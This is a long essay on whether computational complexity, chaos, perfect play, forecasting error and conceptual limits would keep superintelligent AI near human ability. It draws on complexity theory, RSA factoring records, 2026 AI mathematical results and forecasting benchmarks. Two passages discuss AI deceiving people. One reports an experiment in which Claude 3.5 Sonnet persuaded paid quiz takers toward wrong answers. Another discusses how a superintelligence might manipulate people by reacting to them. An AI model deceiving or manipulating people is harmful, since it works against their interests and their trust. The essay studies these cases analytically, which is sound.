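A problem can be decidable and still take too long to solve in practice. Computer scientists measure this by how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the input, such as the number of towns on a delivery route. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is exponential if adding one to $n$ multiplies the number of steps by a constant greater than one, as with $2^n$. The table gives times for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

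| Size $n$ | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.7 milliseconds | 39 billion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle inputs 100 times larger in the same time if the algorithm takes $n^3$ steps, but would add only about 20 to the input size if it takes $2^n$ steps.

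Satisfiability is a standard example of a hard problem. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains it with switches. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. The question is whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

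It is easy to check whether a proposed setting works. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and those that are also quick to solve form the class P, where "quick" means in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and so that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

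NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the cases that arise in practice are often much easier. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planning program that solved a problem about satellites with nearly 20 million on/off variables and 70 million constraints. It took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time needed to translate the problem into that form. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is also NP-hard, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 places.

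Finding an answer that is nearly the best is usually easier still. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that would add at most 4.7 kilometres.

### Whether complexity keeps a superintelligence close to people

The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of interesting problems grows too steeply for AI to race ahead of people. He calculated that if designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes work proportional to $N^2$, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Doubling the capacity for work multiplies the achievable intelligence by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, which is about 70 percent of 2. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued similarly that people who work on computationally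 hard problems need not fear running out of work.

Gwern sets out the reasoning as a series of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
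5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all this is true, no single AI would make much difference. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small one, AI as a whole wouldn't make much difference either.

Gwern replies that the first premise rests on confusing a task with its hardest version. The theorems are usually about exact answers in the worst case, and an agent can often settle for less. It can use a method that works on typical cases or change the problem. A robot that is bad at finding its way around a warehouse can do well once someone paints lines on the floor. Naam's own example was chemistry, where exact calculations quickly become impossible, but chemists get useful results from approximations. Myhrvold mentioned chess and Go, which are very hard in their general forms, but computers already play both far better than people.

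The same examples count against the second premise, because a tour of 85,900 places is not small.

Against the third premise, Gwern points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one has better code, special chips or a million times more processors. This reply is weaker than the first, because if difficulty doubles with each added unit of size, a million times more computing power only lets an agent solve problems about 20 units larger. The reply works well for problems whose difficulty grows more slowly.

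The fourth premise fails wherever agents compete, because a small advantage can bring a large reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who reliably earned one percent a year more than everyone else could make a fortune. Gwern also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and although each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, the combined benefit was enough for people to reach the moon. As for Naam's calculation, an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

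Small advantages also accumulate, which is Gwern's answer to the fifth premise. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94.$$

If we treat this as Komodo's chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A career or a war involves many more than five decisions.

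Finally, an AI could matter even if it were no better than people at hard problems. A world-class human Go player takes 15 years or more to train, while a trained program can be copied. Billions of copies of a human-level mind would greatly change the world.

Gwern's replies show that general theorems about complexity do not keep machines close to human ability, but not that every task leaves much room for improvement. Some useful calculations may have no good shortcut. Physicists, for instance, know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but it is far too hard to solve exactly, and their best practical approximations can be off by several percent. Better approximations may exist, but nobody can guarantee it. Gwern accepts that complexity might limit AI in particular ways, but says that showing this would take a detailed analysis of how computing resources affect performance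 on real tasks.

### Factorising a 2048-bit number

Modern encryption relies on a task for which an approximate answer is useless. In the RSA system, a computer picks two large secret primes and publishes their product. Anyone who recovered the primes from the product could read the messages. The product is commonly 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits.

Unlike a prime such as 97, this number has two nontrivial factors. Once someone has them, a laptop can check them almost instantly by multiplying. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes small enough to be the smaller factor, so nobody could try them all. The best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, avoids most of that work. On a large number $N$ its running time grows roughly as

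$$\exp\!\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

which is slower than exponential growth in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial.

The record as of 1 December 2026 is RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public list of challenges. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports that he factored it with Anthropic's AI model Claude on 19 September 2026, and gives both 135-digit prime factors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that another number on the list had been factored 16 days earlier. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. So AI helped run a known method faster but did not find a better one.

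The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. Multiplying 30 GPU-years by 35 billion gives about a trillion GPU-years, which would take a million GPUs a million years.

Nobody has proved that a much better method doesn't exist, so this may not be a firm limit. Mathematicians believe that factorising is hard for ordinary computers mainly because many people have looked for a fast method and failed. It is known to be easy in principle for quantum computers, because in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factorises in polynomial time. The hardware is a long way behind. The largest number that the site lists as factored with Shor's algorithm is 21. The site also cites a 2025 estimate that a machine with under a million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer,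 could break a 2048-bit key.

In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factorise numbers on ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces them to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results relevant to code-breaking. But Aaronson rejected the rumour of a practical polynomial-time method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

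Even if factorising is as hard as it seems, an intelligent attacker may not need to do it. Gwern lists ways spies have got round encryption, including stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting software flaws. AI can already help with some of this. Newsroom America reports that AI agents working under human supervision at Google DeepMind found two weaknesses in systems that use 1024-bit RSA.

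### Believed limits and proved limits

Experts have been wrong about computational limits before. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers, because it multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old found one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*.

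The 23-year-old was Anatoly Karatsuba, and his trick works even on small numbers. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method needs four products of single digits. Karatsuba's method needs three:

$$2 \times 4 = 8, \qquad 3 \times 1 = 3, \qquad (2+3)(4+1) = 25.$$

Subtracting the first two results from the third gives 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, which is the number of tens in the middle. So the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. If a computer applies the same trick repeatedly to the halves of long numbers, the work falls to about $n^{1.58}$ steps. For numbers with a million digits, that is about 300 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

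By 2019 mathematicians had reduced the work to about $n \log n$ steps. David Harvey, who helped discover that method, wrote in a note in October 2026 that many thought this was the best possible. But that month OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer steps, one of many results that Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

The improvement is tiny: Big O Speedrun, a site that tracks such records, lists it as a reduction of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ in the exponent of $\log n$. To save even one percent, the numbers would have to be far too long to write down in the observable universe. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) calls such algorithms "galactic" because they become useful only at sizes nobody will ever encounter, and it puts most of the recent AI discoveries about algorithms in this category.

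A much more important belief also turned out to be false in October 2026. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm for satisfiability can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Many other results about the difficulty of problems assumed it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof, which it verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that solves the three-switch version of the problem and counts all the solutions. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, the number of switches. If it grew like $\sqrt{n}$, for example, 10,000 switches would require about $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$.

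These are still far too many steps. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possible setting unless there are at least $2^{131{,}071}$ switches or rules, which is more than any computer could store. So the refutation removed a supposed limit on all algorithms but didn't make any real problem easier to solve.

In November 2026 OpenAI answered an old question about linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when all the costs and constraints are simple sums. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make from limited flour and oven time. Polynomial-time algorithms had existed since 1979, but the known ones could need more arithmetic steps when the prices and quantities had more digits. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts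 describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose polynomial bound on the number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. The earlier dependence therefore came from the known methods, not from the problem itself.

A proved limit is different because no later discovery can overturn it, but it holds only under the conditions of the proof. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies, is a good example. Since 1965 the standard algorithm has needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ measurements. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains OpenAI's proof that the true minimum is about

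$$N\sqrt{\log N}$$

operations, give or take very small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million measurements, $\log_2 N$ is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The proof applies to linear circuits, in which every operation forms a weighted sum of two values already available. A superintelligence that used such a circuit could not do better for large $N$, but the theorem does not cover devices that work in other ways.

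Some limits may be stricter than people had hoped. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly, including to run AI models. Many researchers had expected that someone would eventually multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in little more than $n^2$ steps, about as many as it takes to write down the answer. OpenAI claims to have proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). For $n$ = 10,000, that would mean about ten times as many steps as $n^2$, ignoring constant factors.

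Researchers have also proved some limits that they already believed existed. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of the conjecture that VP and VNP are different. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication.

A proof that P and NP are different would rule out a quick general method for satisfiability on any ordinary computer. Aaronson notes, in a passage Gwern quotes, that this limit would plausibly apply to human brains as well. He adds that to outdo people, machines would only need better imperfect shortcuts than evolution gave us, not a quick way to solve every NP problem.

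## Limits from chance, chaos and perfect play

Extra intelligence helps little with some tasks, even though they are coherent and computationally feasible. A player who already makes the best move cannot improve on it, and nobody can reliably predict how a fair coin will land. If most of the tasks people care about were like this, a superintelligence could not do much better than people.

### Games with a perfect strategy

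An adult who knows tic-tac-toe well would draw every game against a superintelligence. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is also a draw if neither player makes a mistake. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) cites their result to show that some problems allow no further improvement. The best human player, world champion Marion Tinsley, was already close to perfect play, losing fewer than ten games in a career of more than forty years.

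Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess games. A perfect player would work backwards from every possible final position, marking each earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss, and then always move to the best position available. Intelligence in this world therefore has a maximum, which Hutter sets at 1. No existing computer can finish this backwards calculation, but programs can get closer and closer to perfect play.

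A different scale could make the maximum score infinite. If a program's intelligence is $I$ on Hutter's scale, then $1/(1-I)$ is 10 for a program at 0.9, 100 for one at 0.99 and infinite for a perfect player. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a perfect player seems to be a thousand times as intelligent as a program at 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports an experiment on how quickly the returns to longer searches shrink in chess. The researchers took 100 positions from games the program Stockfish played against itself. They ran a four-hour search of about 17 billion positions on each one and recorded the three best moves it found. They then checked how often shorter searches picked one of those moves, and found that a search of a billion positions did no better than one of eight million.

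The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, but the chess results are weak support for this. Stockfish already beats every human player when it searches eight million positions per move, so the curve flattens well above the human level. Stockfish was also the standard for judging moves, so a better move that it overlooked would have counted as a mistake. Such moves probably exist, since the paper mentions that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, "crushed" Stockfish in a long match.

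### Hutter's maximum for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight, has a maximum too, namely AIXI's score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \le \Upsilon(\text{AIXI}) \quad \text{for every agent } \pi.$$

AIXI gets the highest score because it plans with the same weights that the measure uses. It treats each weight as the probability of being in that environment, rules out environments that conflict with its observations, and takes the action with the highest average reward across the rest.

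A toy case shows how this works. Suppose there are only two environments, and in each of them the agent presses one of two buttons, twice. In the simpler environment, which has a weight of 1/2, the left button pays half a point per press and the right one pays nothing. In the more complex environment, which has a weight of 1/8, only the right button pays. AIXI presses left first, because that is the better bet, and then presses whichever button it now knows to be the paying one. It earns 1 point in the simpler environment and half a point in the other:

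$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5625$$

An agent that starts with the right button does better in the complex environment but scores only 0.375 overall. No strategy beats 0.5625.

Because the sum includes all computable environments, no computer can calculate the weights exactly, so no machine can be AIXI. Machines could only get closer to it, as in chess. Hutter doesn't know where people are on this scale. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top and doubts that we are already near-optimal at achieving our goals, but he can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny lead in the score might still decide which of two competing agents survives. The theorem shows that general intelligence has an upper bound, but not how far above us that bound is.

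### How chaos limits prediction

Players of tic-tac-toe and chess know the exact position on the board. In most real tasks, people have to measure the situation, and their measurements are never exact. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in those measurements grow exponentially.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles at fixed intervals. An initial error $\varepsilon_0$ grows to $2^n \varepsilon_0$ after $n$ intervals, so if the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\varepsilon_{\max}$, it lasts for

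$$n = \log_2 \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\varepsilon_0}$$

intervals. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds $\log_2 1000$, or about ten, intervals. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests this with a simple rule: every second, square the current number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then about 0.82, then about −1.22, and the numbers never settle into a repeating pattern. Predictions stayed accurate for 49 seconds when the starting number was off by one ten-billionth, and for 74 seconds when the error was a million times smaller.

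Real weather may be even harder to predict. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the measurements are. One reason is that errors in small gusts grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

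AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, points out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its exact behavior. A forecaster cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on 9 March next year, but can say roughly how many wet days that month will have.

### Heninger's game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates a limit of this kind that holds for any intelligence. He considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of $R$ = 2 centimetres and at least $L$ = 5 centimetres from the others. The goal is to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

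Imagine two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance $db$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they have travelled the distance $L$ to the next disk, the gap between them has grown to at least

$$\frac{2L}{R}\, db = 5\, db.$$

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If someone could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces would be at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Greater precision would not help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

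The ceiling is low, but somewhat above the human level. A person who placed the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. A machine that placed it a million times more precisely could follow it for about 12. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict eight more bounces than we can, but he concludes that chaos limits skill as well as prediction, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

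### Steering without long-range prediction

The 12-bounce limit on prediction is real, but it does not limit a player's score. Professional pinball players play consistently well, as Heninger notes. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes Gwern Branwen's reply that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue.

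With feedback, a player could keep the ball bouncing between the disks indefinitely without having atomic precision or predicting more than one bounce ahead. Suppose the player could nudge the ball after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The next bounce would multiply the error by about five, to half a millimetre, and the next nudge would reduce it again.

Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. One commenter in the pinball discussion gives the example of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems correct its movements before they grow. The same commenter mentions Kapitza's pendulum, which stays upside down without any prediction because its pivot vibrates very rapidly. Fast reactions can make up for poor forecasts, and machines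 can react much faster than people.

An agent can also prepare for outcomes that it can neither predict nor control. A reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson observes that people deal with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A farmer with good drainage and a water tank does not need to know whether next summer will be wet or dry. Sometimes the best plan is to avoid the unpredictable part, as people do when they keep their savings in a bank instead of gambling with them.

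*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects more generally that if chaos prevented successful planning, it would prevent human planning too, yet people have built cities and gone to the moon. The argument from chaos therefore works only if humans have already found nearly all the regularities that a planner could use. According to the essay, there is no good reason to believe they have.

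Steering has its own limits. A controller has to keep observing the system and be able to influence it, and a mind that could only think could do neither. Nobody today has the means to push a hurricane off course, for example. Less intelligent opponents who react quickly could also cancel out a cleverer agent's small interventions before their effects built up, as one reply to Heninger and Johnson points out. But these limits depend on an agent's sensors, tools and rivals, so they vary between agents, and some would constrain people more than machines.

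### Predicting and building brains

Heninger and Johnson are especially interested in chaos in the human brain. They report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is not yet known whether the brain as a whole mostly does. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

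The steering reply also applies here. A con artist does not need to predict what a victim will say, only to know how to respond once the victim says it. Another of Heninger and Johnson's readers says that many people are already good at manipulation without being superintelligent. Chaos would be more of an obstacle to a manipulator who had only one chance to influence someone and could not see the effect.

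A much stronger conclusion appears in a book by the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no machine could ever be as intelligent as a person, or even as a crow. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
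2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Therefore, no machine can be as intelligent as a person.

Landgrebe and Smith compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine. They say that getting around the problem would require a bigger mathematical advance than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed one.

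Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows a practical impossibility, not a logical one. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no known type of mathematical model fits complex systems, but they do not prove that no other types exist. Rapaport suspects that they have not considered every possibility even in simpler cases. For example, they write that a computer can handle three types of logic, and he names three more.

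He also doubts that the model would have to be as good as they demand. Human drivers are not perfect, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a mind, which means doing things the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Many AI researchers aim only to simulate.

That distinction counts against the first premise, on which Landgrebe and Smith's whole argument depends. They consider other routes to machine intelligence and reject them, but the systems that found new algorithms and settled old conjectures in 2026 learned from data, and their makers did not need a model that predicts a human brain. These systems show that a machine can get very far in a demanding field without emulating a brain. They do not refute the book's conclusion, because they still fail at some things people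 find easy.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right, their argument would limit software, not every possible mind. Both accept that human brains obey the laws of physics and have human intelligence.

### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people at tasks such as chess, where speed matters, but they expect few such tasks in the real world. They think that in many other areas chance causes a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to that limit.

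They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50 percent always scores 0.5. If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning, a forecaster who says so will score 0.42 on average, and nobody can average better than that. A forecaster who says 60 percent will average 0.44. Chance contributes most of both scores, so it can take many questions to tell a good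 forecaster from the best possible one.

How much of a forecast's error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out. A person watching a coin in the air can only guess how it will land, but a robot with a high-speed camera could calculate it easily.

Ordinary forecasters are clearly below the ceiling on accuracy. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes a tournament in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25 after a year, compared with 0.37 for the others (lower is better). They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. How much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be is an open question.

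ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, but not clearly more accurate. This happened sooner than some had expected. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

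However, the superforecasters did not compete with the newest systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that their score comes from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Market prices are a harder standard, because they combine the judgements of many people. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, most of which had enough settled market questions to test. None of those tested reliably beat the market price they had been given, although one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close.

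Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found the same thing in football. They had four leading AI models search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The models picked the same most likely result in 92 percent of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their returns on imaginary bets ranged from a loss of 18 percent to a gain of 10 percent, a gain that luck could easily explain over 104 bets.

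Some papers claim that AI has beaten the best human forecasters, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on their results because they used questions that had already been settled, and information about the answers can leak into such tests. In one of these papers, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd, where lower is better. Without a statistical adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

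So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but it would look much the same if AI had just matched people and would later surpass them. Competition also makes the market test hard to interpret. Traders profit by finding mistakes in prices, so prices contain few mistakes that traders know how to find. This would bring prices close to the limit of human ability even if much better forecasts were possible.

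The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader in a chat tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when it was steering people towards wrong answers, which cost them money.

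Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the human persuaders were not trained professionals and that little money was at stake. They criticise an earlier study on similar grounds, because some of its subjects had nothing to lose by being persuaded and others risked only a £20 bonus. The quiz takers also thought the wrong answers were right, so they did not know they were acting against their interests. Talking someone into a choice they know will harm them may be much harder. Still, deception is one of the main ways people persuade others to harm themselves, and a machine that is better at it has a real advantage. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* goes further and says that both predictions are already false or soon will be, though this is not yet clear for forecasting.

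### Small advantages over many decisions

Small advantages add up, as Gwern argued about chess programs, so even if intelligence can improve a single decision only slightly, it can still make a large difference over a long series of them. A gambler with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has a 54 percent chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 98 percent chance after 10,000.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes this, although it argues that machines will be only slightly better than people at planning. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games. A program that predicts share prices five seconds further ahead than its competitors can dominate trading. The paper adds that an accountant who finds 3 percent more tax savings will get the clients.

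A small edge adds up only over many decisions, and only if no single loss is ruinous. A government deciding once whether to go to war gains little from an adviser who is right 51 percent of the time. An edge can also disappear when rivals copy it. But many company and government tasks repeat, and a machine that makes millions of similar decisions can benefit from a small edge far more often than one person can.

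### How far away the limits are

Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence has limits, but Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, warns against assuming that they are far away. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships, based on the tendency of primate species with bigger brains to live in bigger groups. Intelligence might have similar limits. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to them, or that they must be far beyond us. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and was arguing only against runaway growth.

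Yampolskiy replies that the limits certainly exist but may be too distant to matter in practice. He and Walsh also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each improvement to an AI were half the size of the one before, its intelligence might never more than double, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to any amount, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... He is right, but that series takes more than 12,000 steps to reach 10. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy gives evidence about how the gains would actually shrink.

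Sotala gives some reasons to expect that minds could be much more intelligent than people. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in food, and their signals travel slowly. These limits are unrelated to how difficult physics or medicine is, so it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from intelligence ran out at the largest brain a human can have. The argument is a good one about intelligence in general, but it is weaker when applied to any single task, since people can already play some games, such as tic-tac-toe, perfectly.

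His other evidence comes from a long study of gifted Americans. Among the most able 1 percent of young people, 32 percent of the top quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20 percent of the bottom quarter and about 1 percent of the general population. The top quarter also earned about twice as many patents per person, if the share who had any patent is a fair guide. Greater ability apparently still leads to greater achievement at the top of the human range, but we can't tell from these figures whether this would remain true far above it.

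Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits and that no AI could make a plan covering every possibility, but he does not think this puts a meaningful upper limit on what AI could do. Experts in most games don't plan every move in advance either, and they beat novices by responding better as the game goes on. He adds that a field can become more predictable when people understand it better. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

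The laws of physics allow much more computing than brains or present machines can perform. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody knows how to build anything close to that, but the limit is far above any estimate for the human brain, so physics alone would not keep machines near our level.

Progress could still stop much earlier, at one of the lower limits that Ord lists, such as energy or training data. Energy could be a limit because the Sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and an AI could reach the others only slowly. Much of what people know is unwritten, so an AI might be unable to learn some skills however intelligent it was. The lowest limit on Ord's list is a weakness in the first AI that starts to improve itself. Such a weakness could make one self-improving system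 stop at a much lower level than another.

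## The view that some truths lie beyond what a given mind can conceive

A mind with unlimited time, energy and data might still lack the concepts that a problem requires, as a dog lacks the concept of a mortgage. Several philosophers and scientists think that people similarly lack the concepts needed to understand some truths. If they are right, the argument that a mind cannot go beyond what it can conceive is partly sound, but how far this limits a superintelligence depends on whether it would also lack the concepts that people lack.

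### McGinn's definition of cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's main example is consciousness. A brain can feel things even though none of its billions of cells can, and nobody knows how. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that this has an ordinary natural explanation that people will never be able to find.

Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of the property or an understanding of the theory. A rat may be closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to things that people can grasp. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. For example, monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but every monkey contains electrons.

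A mind can conceive of things it cannot perceive, so a limit on perception is not enough for closure. Physicists have an excellent concept of radio waves, for example, though nobody can see them. McGinn imagines a mind that could conceive only of what it could perceive. He calls it a Humean mind, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that all ideas are copies of impressions. A Humean mind could watch a kettle boil and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not conceive of molecules. The argument from experience would be right about such a mind. McGinn thinks human minds are different, because people understand atoms. But human minds must also work on some principles, and nothing guarantees that these allow people to solve every problem they can notice.

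To argue that consciousness is such a problem, McGinn considers the ways people might find its explanation. Introspection reveals feelings but not how they depend on the brain. When people look at a brain, they see an object in space, and no spatial arrangement of parts seems to explain why anything feels like something. Scientists often infer things they cannot observe, but McGinn thinks these inferences stay close to the data. People formed the concept of a molecule, for instance, by imagining much smaller versions of familiar objects. He argues that scientists need only more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain, so they will never infer the property that explains consciousness.

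McGinn's step about inference is doubtful, because physicists arrived at the concept of a quantum state even though it is not a small version of anything familiar. He also considers inward and outward observation mostly separately, but a scientist can compare her own feelings with a scan of her own brain, and a theory could try to explain both together.

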